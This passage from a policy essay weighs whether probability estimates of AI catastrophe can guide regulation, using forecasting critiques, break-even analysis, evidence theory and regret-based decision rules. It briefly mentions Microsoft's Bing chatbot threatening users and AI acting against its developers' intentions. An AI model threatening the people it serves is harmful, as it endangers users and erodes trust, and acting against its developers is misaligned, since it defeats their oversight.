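The 2023 edition classed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuing challenge rather than a single emergency, and gave it no likelihood band. Existing estimates would put it in different bands. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 0.3% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, which would fall in the second band. The 2026 Delphi study's averages for catastrophe within five years would mostly fall in the fourth, largely because its definition of catastrophe included financial losses. To choose a band, officials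 would have to define a specific scenario before asking for probability estimates.

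## Are estimates of extreme AI risk too unreliable to inform policy?

To place extreme AI risk in a likelihood band, officials would have to rely on somebody's estimate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against governments using such estimates, especially to justify restricting AI development. They don't object to the forecasts as academic work and think companies may find them helpful.

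They argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways: by counting similar past events, by calculating from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. They think all three fail for human extinction from AI. They also suspect that the estimates are too high. In their view, a government must be able to explain burdensome restrictions to the people who bear the burden.

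### No similar cases and no theory

Car insurers base prices on past accidents among similar drivers. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For political events, it is less clear which past cases are similar. Tetlock has suggested that Greece's possible exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction from AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these comparisons helps determine whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

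Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argues that governments already have to judge dangers with almost no precedent, such as nuclear escalation. She worked at Metaculus, a forecasting website whose users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before it happened, when commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. The forecast was good, but it is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because it gave the invasion only 1.4 times the probability that a coin toss would have. Forecasters can also learn from many past invasions, whereas they have no past extinction of our species to learn from.

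Even a large dataset may be a poor guide to events far more extreme than those it records. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extends a curve that researchers had fitted to the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to cover the whole human population. This gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from terrorism within 50 years. But the data cover about three orders of magnitude and the extension adds seven more, so a slight bend in the curve could reduce the estimate by a factor of a thousand.

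Astronomers can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact without having observed one. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can use theory to model how frequency falls as energy rises, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. Researchers have no comparable law for AI. Some estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain, but those estimates don't address whether people would keep control of it.

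The chance of an AI catastrophe depends on what companies and governments do, so a single probability doesn't show how much any policy would change it. Asteroid forecasts can avoid this problem because astronomers can calculate the chance of a collision without considering what people might do to prevent it. Governments can at least use conditional forecasts, like those for epidemics with and without safeguards, to estimate a policy's effect.

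Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore largely right that nobody can calculate the probability of extinction from AI. The step-by-step models of cyber and biological attacks provide some theoretical basis for estimating the risk of misuse, but hardly any for estimating the risk of loss of control.

### What remains is judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, even after months of argument, an AI expert at the upper quartile put the chance of extinction at least 100 times as high as a superforecaster at the lower quartile did. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the participants' written reasons and found mostly speculation, such as that AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, or might look for resources in space and leave people alone.

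Hickman thinks numbers are useful because they show where people disagree. She imagines a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at 1 in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. The sceptic sees a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day, and the worried person sees an 80% chance. If the attack happens, the sceptic raises their estimate of existential risk to 1 in 1,000, while the worried person raises theirs only to 10.2%.

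The sceptic's numbers don't fit together. By the rule that limited how far the sceptics could move in the follow-up to that tournament, a 1% warning can raise a 1-in-a-million risk to at most

$$\frac{0.000001}{0.01}=\frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

Someone who moves to 1 in 1,000 must also have changed their mind about the original estimate. This supports both sides of the debate. The inconsistency is visible only because Hickman used numbers, but a probability that someone would raise a thousandfold after one news story was never a firm basis for policy.

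Replacing numbers with words doesn't solve the problem. Hickman points to a test in which 23 NATO officers interpreted ordinary phrases for likelihood very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as an example of people turning vague fears into numbers and then back into vague fears. Yet they too seem to find a number useful for saying what counts as low. They say Khan's figure is about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist, which puts their cut-off near 1 in 7,000.

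### Can a track record expose an overestimate?

People might trust a forecaster who can't explain an estimate but has a good track record. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no realistic track record would show that a forecaster tends to overestimate rare events.

They imagine two forecasters. F knows the true probability of every event and states it. G knows it too but never states a probability below 1%, so G gives 1% to an event with a true chance of 1 in a million. Each answers a different set of questions, and the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. How many questions would it take for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G?

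Two scoring rules are common. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If $\varepsilon$ is G's floor, F's average advantage per question is about

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}=0.000025\ \text{(logarithmic)},\qquad \frac{\varepsilon^3}{3}\approx 0.0000003\ \text{(Brier)}.$$

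Only one question in a hundred has a true probability below G's floor, and luck on the other 99 outweighs the difference in scores. The number of questions needed to detect that difference grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$ under the logarithmic score and $1/\varepsilon^6$ under the Brier score. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that gives 100 million and a trillion questions, respectively. These figures omit constant factors, which would raise the first one. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that overestimates of this kind are "simply empirically undetectable".

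The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends heavily on the set-up. Tournaments usually give everyone the same questions. F and G would then score identically on 99% of them, so the luck there would cancel out. Under the logarithmic score, the variance of the gap between them falls to about $\varepsilon^2/4$, and the number of questions needed is roughly

$$N\approx\frac{1.645^2\times \varepsilon^2/4}{(\varepsilon^2/4)^2}\approx\frac{11}{\varepsilon^2}\approx 110{,}000.$$

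The Brier score gives about 80,000, which is still too many for any tournament but a thousand times fewer than 100 million and over ten million times fewer than a trillion.

The other assumption matters even more. Someone who wants to know whether a forecaster overstates rare events wouldn't spread the questions evenly from 0 to 1. They would ask only about rare events, such as whether a particular volcano will have a major eruption this year. Suppose G gives 1% to each of 500 independent questions and none of the events happens. If 1% had been right every time, the chance of that would be

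$$0.99^{500}\approx 0.0066,$$

or about 0.7%. By the $3/n$ rule, even 300 questions would be enough to cast doubt on G at the usual 5% level. If a rival had said 1 in a million each time, the 500 non-events would favour the rival by about 150 to 1. The test can also go the other way, because a single event among the 500 would favour G by about 66 to 1.

This test is weaker when the events are correlated. If the 500 questions fell into 50 groups of ten whose events always happened together or not at all, they would count as only 50 questions, and a forecaster who was right to say 1% would see no events about 60% of the time. The test also needs more questions when the probabilities are smaller, about 3,000 for a forecaster who regularly says 1 in 1,000.

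So an organiser could detect the habit that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but nobody has shown that skill on such questions carries over to forecasting AI catastrophe. In their example, nobody should believe a forecaster who predicts that aliens will land within a year, even one with an excellent record on elections. Passing a test about volcanoes would be nearly as irrelevant to a forecast of AI catastrophe. Failing it would be more informative, because someone who gives 1% to every unlikely event probably has no particular reason for giving 1% to extinction from AI.

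Another obstacle is that nobody can yet check forecasts about 2100. The 2022 tournament partly avoided this by rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. In a trial on the effects of COVID policies, the method worked as well as ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the tournament's published medians now give everyone an obvious number to aim for. If future estimates are more similar, that might only be because forecasters have read the earlier report.

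### Are the estimates too high?

People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and their colleagues then reinforce the belief. Narayanan and Kapoor say that among people who work on AI safety, a high estimate of the risk can be a sign of commitment. Forecasting also attracts people from effective altruism, where worry about AI is common. Because little evidence arrives to change their minds, forecasters may largely keep the opinions they started with.

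Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting a number near the top of their range of estimates, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens. The best number to report under this score is actually the mean of the range. The mean can be far above the median, but it is also the probability that the forecaster's beliefs imply for a single event, as with the uncertain pipe-break frequencies. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that the rule rewards the mean, but suggest that the median may be closer to a person's "true belief". They and the forecasters therefore disagree about which statistic to report, and reporting the mean does not inflate the estimate.

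titotal, who also thinks the estimates uninformative, describes biases in both directions. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might give a 5% chance to a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years because a lower figure would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so the modest-sounding answer is 700 times too high. On the other hand, people tend to expect the future to resemble the present, which leads them to underestimate disasters. The superforecasters' poor record on AI progress looks more like this second mistake.

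Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but find those reasons less persuasive and set them aside. They argue that the burden of evidence is "asymmetric" because advocates of restrictions rely on high estimates. Their case that the numbers are misleadingly high depends partly on placing the burden of evidence on those advocates.

### Who has to prove what?

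Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. Such a ban would immediately burden identifiable people and companies. If the government could offer them only a panel's 3% estimate of the risk, they would have no reasoning to examine. At Yucca Mountain, by contrast, critics could read and dispute each volcanologist's assumptions.

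US law already imposes part of this duty. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how free-speech protections and administrative law could make rules for licensing AI models vulnerable in court.

But uncertainty about a risk undermines confidence that it is low as much as confidence that it is high. If nobody can tell 1% from 1 in a million, nobody can assure the public that the risk is 1 in a million. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which expects very rapid AI progress, objects to the assumption that someone who is uncertain enough should "act as if you're certain that it's safe". Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Hickman asks by how much, and they have no better data for answering her than the forecasters have.

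The AI Futures Project likens their attitude to that of commentators in early March 2020 who thought a COVID pandemic too speculative to worry about. Such an example is easy to pick in hindsight, and the group itself mentions the unfounded scare over Halley's Comet in 1910. Forecasters of COVID also had daily case counts and records of earlier pandemics, the kind of evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing for AI.

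The principle about freedom doesn't settle the matter either. A company that releases a dangerous model also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and reasonable people can reject the company's belief that the model is safe enough. Kolt (2024) argues that AI developers are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm their systems cause. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the state needs more justification to coerce people than to leave harm by others unprevented. Many people accept that, but it supports a higher standard of proof for restrictions, not a ban on them whenever the risk is uncertain.

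The burden of proof doesn't always fall on the regulator. Operators of US reactors, for example, have to show the NRC that their cooling systems would cope with a broken pipe. Legislators chose to put the burden there, and they could choose differently for different AI rules. It seems reasonable to ask for more evidence as a restriction becomes more costly and harder to reverse. By that standard, a duty to report serious accidents would need little more than a credible account of how harm could happen. A ban on open models would need much more evidence, and a survey average wouldn't be enough.

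Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this position when they discuss what forecasters should publish. They praise the tournament for disclosing its methods and reasoning, and say policymakers should ignore surveys that report only aggregate numbers. They also see a role for forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where forecasters can build a relevant track record.

### Speculative risks and extraordinary measures

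The two authors developed their argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call a risk speculative if research might show that it is zero. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. They also classify catastrophic misalignment as speculative, meaning disaster from an AI that acts against the intentions of its developer or user. They don't count nuclear war as speculative, because observation is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty about it.

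The AI Futures Project rejects this distinction between AI and nuclear war. Facts that nobody yet knows, such as China's plans for Taiwan, could settle much of the uncertainty about nuclear war too. Forecasts of nuclear war also vary widely. Metaculus users' estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% at the lower quartile to 40% at the upper, and two groups of skilled forecasters once gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed tenfold. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI risk is harder to estimate, but thinks the difference is one of degree.

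Cooke and Goossens found it similarly hard to distinguish aleatory from epistemic uncertainty for radioactive dust. Even where the distinction is clear, it doesn't justify ignoring the risk. Until the measurements came in, 2% was the right probability to use for YR4. If a risk is speculative, that is a good reason to do research, which might resolve the uncertainty.

The 2025 essay does recommend more research, along with monitoring of how people use AI and where it fails. It also recommends policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if its assumptions turned out to be wrong. It groups policies such as early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and better defences against cyberattacks under resilience, the ability to limit and recover from harm from any source.

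One of their recommendations fails their own test. They want policymakers to cautiously pursue measures such as encouraging open model releases, although they admit that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Anyone who accepts that trade-off must think superintelligence is fairly unlikely, or at least far enough away to leave time to change course, and that is a judgement about probability even without a number.

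By May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had proposed a graded burden of proof. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who concluded in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI is not a normal technology and that its dangers could justify extraordinary regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor give three signs that a measure is extraordinary: it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these apply, the stronger the justification has to be. They rate voluntary testing before release as mild and export controls on chips as modest.

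This version relies less on forecasts being unreliable and more on the drawbacks of restriction. The authors argue that models anyone can download were only months behind the best ones, so limits on access would gain little time unless governments kept tightening them. They ask supporters of restrictions where they would stop, and whether they would require approval for every new model or limit where researchers may travel. They also point out that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking.

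These are fair questions, and a government could answer them without agreeing on a probability of extinction. But the paper's case also depends on forecasts, including how long competitors would take to catch up and whether defenders would gain more from AI than attackers. These forecasts are easier to check than forecasts of extinction, though a government may have to act before it can check them.

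### How much evidence should policy wait for?

A related dispute is over how much evidence AI policy in general should require. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers make major commitments. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard leads governments to neglect dangers that are new or hard to measure. A short record of success is weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it was destroyed on its tenth, and nine successes alone show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 28%.

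The companies that regulation would affect also hold much of the relevant evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Casper and colleagues complain that the company never published a report explaining why. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, a 2026 study of public comments to US agencies, cites earlier warnings that regulated firms can gain control of decisions through the volume and complexity of the information they supply. If a regulator must have strong evidence before it can require companies to disclose any, a company can delay regulation by withholding what it has.

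Casper and colleagues compare recent calls for more evidence about AI to a cancer doctor telling Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without more evidence. The comparison shows how an industry can exploit such calls, but people also asked for evidence when they doubted alarms that proved false. Casper and colleagues make a better argument when they say governments should begin with rules that produce information, because these need less justification than rules that restrict what companies may build.

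The two sides seem to have moved closer on this point. In June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor had requested. Bommasani was a lead writer, and Narayanan was among the reviewers of the draft. The report counts modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened. It notes that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm and says that California needs ways to govern AI nonetheless. It favours public disclosure, outside testing, whistleblower protection and reporting of harmful incidents, most of which Narayanan and Kapoor also support.

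None of these measures requires a government to decide whether the risk is 1% or 1 in a million, but they take time to set up. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for preparing governments for AI that could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, estimates that building the necessary institutions will take years. If so, officials who wait until AI has dangerous abilities will have to decide on restrictions before they have anyone able to judge the evidence.

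## How can a regulator decide when the probability itself is in doubt?

Even rules that mainly produce information have costs. If a government required independent testers to examine every advanced AI model before release, companies would have to pay for the tests and wait for the results. Officials would have to decide whether the added safety was worth the expense and delay. They can start by asking how likely a disaster would have to be for the rule's expected benefits to equal its costs, even if they don't know the actual probability.

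### The break-even probability

Economists call this break-even analysis. Suppose a measure costs $C$ a year and removes a fraction $r$ of a yearly risk $p$ of losing $L$. It prevents an expected loss of $prL$ a year, so it pays for itself when

$$p>\frac{C}{rL}.$$

As an invented example, let mandatory testing cost 1 billion dollars a year and remove 10% of the risk of a disaster that would cost 100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. The break-even probability is

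$$\frac{10^{9}}{0.1\times 10^{14}}=10^{-4},$$

or 0.01% a year. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the 2022 tournament's median estimates of extinction from AI come to about 0.04% a year for the AI experts and 0.005% for the superforecasters. On the experts' figure, testing prevents an expected loss of about $4 billion a year and is a bargain. On the superforecasters' figure it prevents about $0.5 billion, half of what it costs.

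US agencies already do this kind of calculation when they can't put a value on a rule's benefits, as their guidance, Circular A-4, recommends. The White House budget office replaced the 2003 version of the circular but reinstated it in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used the method for a rule against deliberate contamination of food. The FDA's *FSMA Intentional Adulteration FRIA* estimates that the rule would break even if it prevented one attack every 270 to 470 years that would have killed thousands of people. If the rule stopped only half of such attacks, it would break even if one would otherwise occur every 135 to 235 years.

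A regulator can sometimes decide by using the break-even point, the number of harmful events a measure would have to prevent to justify its cost. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* calculates that increased US security spending would have to stop 167 attacks a year, each causing $1 billion in damage, to be worth the money. That is nearly one every two days, so a regulator can doubt that the spending is worthwhile without knowing the precise probability of an attack.

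Sunstein, who had run the White House office that reviews regulations, argues in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) that the method works best when an agency can put at least a lower or upper bound on the benefits. Without bounds, he suggests comparing the benefits with something that already has a price. In 2014, for example, the Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new cars, although the measurable benefits fell at least $200 million short of the costs. The department valued preventing one death at about $9 million, so the unmeasured benefits, such as sparing parents the anguish of running over their own child, had to be worth at least as much as preventing 22 more deaths. For AI testing, the two groups' estimates provide bounds, but the break-even point lies between them.

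The testing example is also too simple, in ways that can reverse its conclusion. The tournament's estimates are for extinction, which would cost far more than the example's $100 trillion. The US now values preventing one death at $13 million, so eight billion lives would be worth about $100,000 trillion, and the break-even probability would fall to 1 in 10 million a year. The superforecasters' estimate is about 500 times higher, so both groups ought to favour testing.

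The decision then depends on $r$, the share of extinction risk that outside testing would remove, which nobody has elicited. If it is 0.01% instead of 10%, the break-even point returns to 1 in 10,000 a year and the two groups disagree again. The value of $r$ is also unlikely to stay fixed. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) rejected simply multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence for terrorism, because a choice that changes one also influences the others. AI companies could likewise respond to mandatory tests by training models to pass them.

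The example also ignores the cost of delaying useful products and the smaller disasters that testing might prevent. It spreads the risk evenly over the century, although most of the risk presumably comes after AI becomes much more capable. A rule that isn't worth its cost this year could therefore be well worth it in ten years.

### Belief and Plausibility

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends that policymakers also ask experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He draws on evidence theory, a branch of mathematics from the 1960s and 1970s that measures ignorance separately from chance.

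Suppose someone has seen only three faces of a fair six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one face has a star, so the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, which is called its Belief. At least two faces have no star, so the chance is at most 4/6, which is called its Plausibility. Someone who had to name a single probability might say 1/3, since one of the three visible faces has a star. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from not knowing what is on the other three faces, and would disappear if the person could see them.

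An expert on AI can divide 100% between catastrophe, no catastrophe and "don't know". Belief in catastrophe is the catastrophe share, and Plausibility is that share plus the "don't know" share. Lohn calculates probability from the catastrophe and no-catastrophe shares alone, so a probability of 25% could mean 25% catastrophe, 75% no catastrophe and 0% "don't know", or it could mean 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%. A legislator would surely want to know which, because the Plausibility of catastrophe is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second.

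Combining several experts' estimates is harder. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% count as evidence against catastrophe, the weight on both agreeing that it will happen is $0.15\times0.20=0.03$, and the weight on both agreeing that it won't is $0.85\times0.80=0.68$. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's evidence supports catastrophe and the other's supports no catastrophe.

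Dempster's rule discards the conflict of 0.29 and rescales the remaining 0.71 to 1, giving $0.03/0.71\approx0.042$ for both Belief and Plausibility. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief stays at 0.03 and Plausibility is $0.03+0.29=0.32$. The result also depends on what the experts meant by the rest of their answers.

| Reading of the other 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
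|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against, from experts who are only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| The same | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

Dempster's rule combines expert estimates of 15% and 20% into 4% because it treats them as independent evidence. Both experts think catastrophe is unlikely, so each estimate strengthens the case against it. But AI experts have mostly read the same papers, so their estimates are not independent. For shared evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, a relative of the geometric mean, which would combine these two estimates into about 17%.

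Lohn acknowledges that no combination rule is always best and that some lead to paradoxes. He also says that experts have had more practice with probabilities than with Beliefs, so their Beliefs may be less accurate, and that policymakers should be as sceptical of Beliefs as they are of probabilities. His main aim is to communicate uncertainty better.

The best-known paradox comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure that it is concussion, and each gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule makes a tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis that neither doctor ruled out. Yager's rule avoids this by assigning 99.99% of the weight to ignorance, which is safer but gives the doctors little to act on.

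Citing Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the theory, Lohn also warns that Belief and Plausibility aren't always lower and upper bounds on a probability. If they aren't, a regulator can't put them into the break-even formula, because Belief multiplied by a loss is not an expected loss. The imprecise probabilities in the tipping-point study don't have this problem, because Kriegler and colleagues defined them as betting prices.

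Lohn's two extra questions take little effort and are worth asking. The combination rules are less useful to a regulator, because they can give a Belief of 3% or 32% from the same two experts. Plausibility will also be close to 1 for almost any new danger that nobody has studied, so it helps little in choosing between dangers.

### Choosing without a single probability

Economists and climate researchers have rules for making decisions when the probability could lie anywhere in a range. We can compare these rules using the tournament's range of 0.005% to 0.04% a year and the same $100 trillion loss. We also add a third option, strict licensing of AI models, which costs $15 billion a year and halves the risk. The figures below are in billions of dollars a year and include the cost of the policy and the expected loss that remains.

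| Policy | Total if the risk is 0.005% | Total if the risk is 0.04% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 5 | 40 | 5 |
| Mandatory outside testing | 5.5 | 37 | 2 |
| Strict licensing | 17.5 | 35 | 12.5 |

A regulator who acts on the worst credible probability looks only at the 0.04% column and chooses licensing. Planners who use bank stress tests or California's High sea-level scenario similarly prepare for a severe case without stating its probability. The rule is simple and protects against the outcome people fear most. But *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, finds that it is often too conservative. In the example, the regulator would still choose licensing even if the lower end of the range were zero. The rule also gives great power to whoever decides which estimates are credible, because adding one pessimistic expert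 can change the policy.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an AI Futures Project proposal to cap the existential risk that each leading company may impose, for example at 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. (That is about 11% a year, or roughly 300 times the tournament experts' estimate.) Companies need a minimum amount of safety knowledge to stay below such a ceiling, and nobody knows how fast research will produce it. A regulator who promises both a ceiling and a deadline must therefore plan for the slowest progress that the evidence can't rule out. Better evidence about the speed of safety research lowers the cost to customers. The paper is a preprint whose author used an AI model to derive and check the algebra, but this conclusion makes sense, because a regulator who can rule out the slowest progress can use a less costly plan.

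A regulator can look for a policy that does acceptably across the whole range of probabilities, instead of focusing on the worst case. One way is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between a policy's result and the best result available at the same probability. Testing's largest regret is $2 billion, which is how much more it costs than licensing at a probability of 0.04%. Every other policy has a larger maximum regret, so a regulator using this rule chooses testing. Climate economists have applied the same rule when they were unsure how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and how much damage warming does.

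Minimizing the maximum regret seems to suit AI better than planning for the worst case, because it also counts the losses from excessive caution. But the result still depends on the ends of the probability range. If the upper end were 0.1% instead of 0.04%, licensing would have the smallest maximum regret. Adding another policy to the list can also change the result, even if nobody would choose that policy.

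A regulator might also choose a policy that it can change as evidence arrives. If the two probabilities are equally likely, testing is the cheapest policy, at an average of $21.25 billion a year. If research revealed which probability was right, the regulator could drop the new rules if it was the lower one and require licensing if it was the higher one, for an average of $20 billion a year. Knowing the right probability would be worth $1.25 billion a year, which is more than the tests cost.

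Outside testing is worth favouring both because it reduces risk directly and because it can supply some of that knowledge. It also delays irreversible steps, such as releasing a model for anyone to download. But tests of what models can do won't settle the probability of extinction, and more research can widen the range of estimates, as it did for the ice sheets. If dangerous abilities arrive sooner than expected, a regulator who waited for evidence may have no time left to act on it.

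### Precaution

Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing action against serious harm. The legal scholar John McGinnis rejects this kind of argument for AI, arguing that the benefits are certain and that there is no consensus that the existential risk is real. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) defends precaution, but with a limit on its cost. The UN climate convention, for instance, calls for precautionary measures to be cost-effective. A measure is cost-effective if it is the cheapest way to reach a goal, even if no one has shown that the benefits of reaching that goal exceed the costs.

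By this standard, outside testing is easy to defend, provided that no cheaper measure would reduce the risk as much. But the principle doesn't specify how large the reduction should be, so supporters of testing, licensing and a complete halt can all appeal to it. The difficulty is clearest with a halt. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out the possible errors for a proposed treaty against work towards superintelligent AI. If governments refuse to sign and the warnings are right, humanity could die out. If they sign and the warnings are wrong, they may give up medical, scientific and economic advances and fall behind countries that stay out. Both errors are serious, and weighing them against each other again requires a judgment about how likely the warnings are to be right.

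### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

When the possible loss is large enough, even a tiny probability can seem to justify almost any measure. Suppose a government counts the trillion future people who would never be born if humanity went extinct, and values each life at $13 million. Mandatory testing would then break even at less than one chance in a billion a year. No panel can tell one in a billion from one in a trillion, so anyone who describes a terrible enough catastrophe could demand money to prevent it.

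At such low probabilities, it is also hard to know whether a measure helps. Outside testing might catch a dangerous model, but it might also reassure governments too much or lead some developers to work in secret. If testing is as likely to raise the risk by 10% as to lower it by 10%, its expected benefit is zero, however large the potential loss.

One solution is to ignore probabilities below a cut-off, as federal rules did at Yucca Mountain for events with less than a 1-in-100-million chance of happening each year. This is practical, but someone has to choose the cut-off, and an analyst can get below it by dividing one danger into many small ones. Another is to cap the value or harm assigned to any outcome.

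The second approach matters a great deal in Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models what chance of doom a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for the rapid growth that very advanced AI might bring. The baseline assumes that extra wealth can improve life only up to a limit. The planner would then pay a great deal to prevent extinction, and might prefer not to develop such AI at all if the risk couldn't be reduced to zero. If wealth can improve life without limit, the gains from abundance can outweigh extinction, though the planner would still pay heavily to reduce the danger. Whether to build such AI therefore depends partly on an assumption about human welfare that AI experts can't check.

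The experts' estimates for AI are not tiny in this sense, since even the superforecasters' figure is thousands of times the Yucca Mountain cut-off. A government might reasonably doubt that figure, but if it accepted the figure, it couldn't dismiss the danger as too improbable to consider.

### The number nobody states

Some officials would prefer not to give a probability. The usual objection is that they will then act on one without stating it. Sunstein similarly argues that a government which refuses to price a benefit still spends a specific amount on it. If officials reject the testing rule because it isn't worth $1 billion a year, and they accept the other figures in the first example, they are treating the risk as below 0.01% a year.

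When a regulator leaves out an estimate, the missing number is often treated as zero. The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) cites a study of US education rules in which 71% of the official analyses gave a dollar figure for costs and only 4% gave one for benefits. Courts have sometimes objected to missing estimates. When the Securities and Exchange Commission said that it couldn't reliably determine the costs of a rule on mutual funds, a federal appeals court said it had to "hazard a guess".

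Officials can't avoid the trade-off, but their decision shows less about their beliefs than the objection implies. Rejecting the testing rule shows at most that they put $prL$ below $1 billion. They may think that the disaster is improbable, that the tests won't work, or that the loss would be smaller. A regulator who chooses testing to minimise regret hasn't settled on any probability between 0.005% and 0.04%, but can still publish the range, the break-even point and the assumed effect of the tests. A critic who thinks testing would remove 1% of the risk instead of 10% can then redo the calculation.
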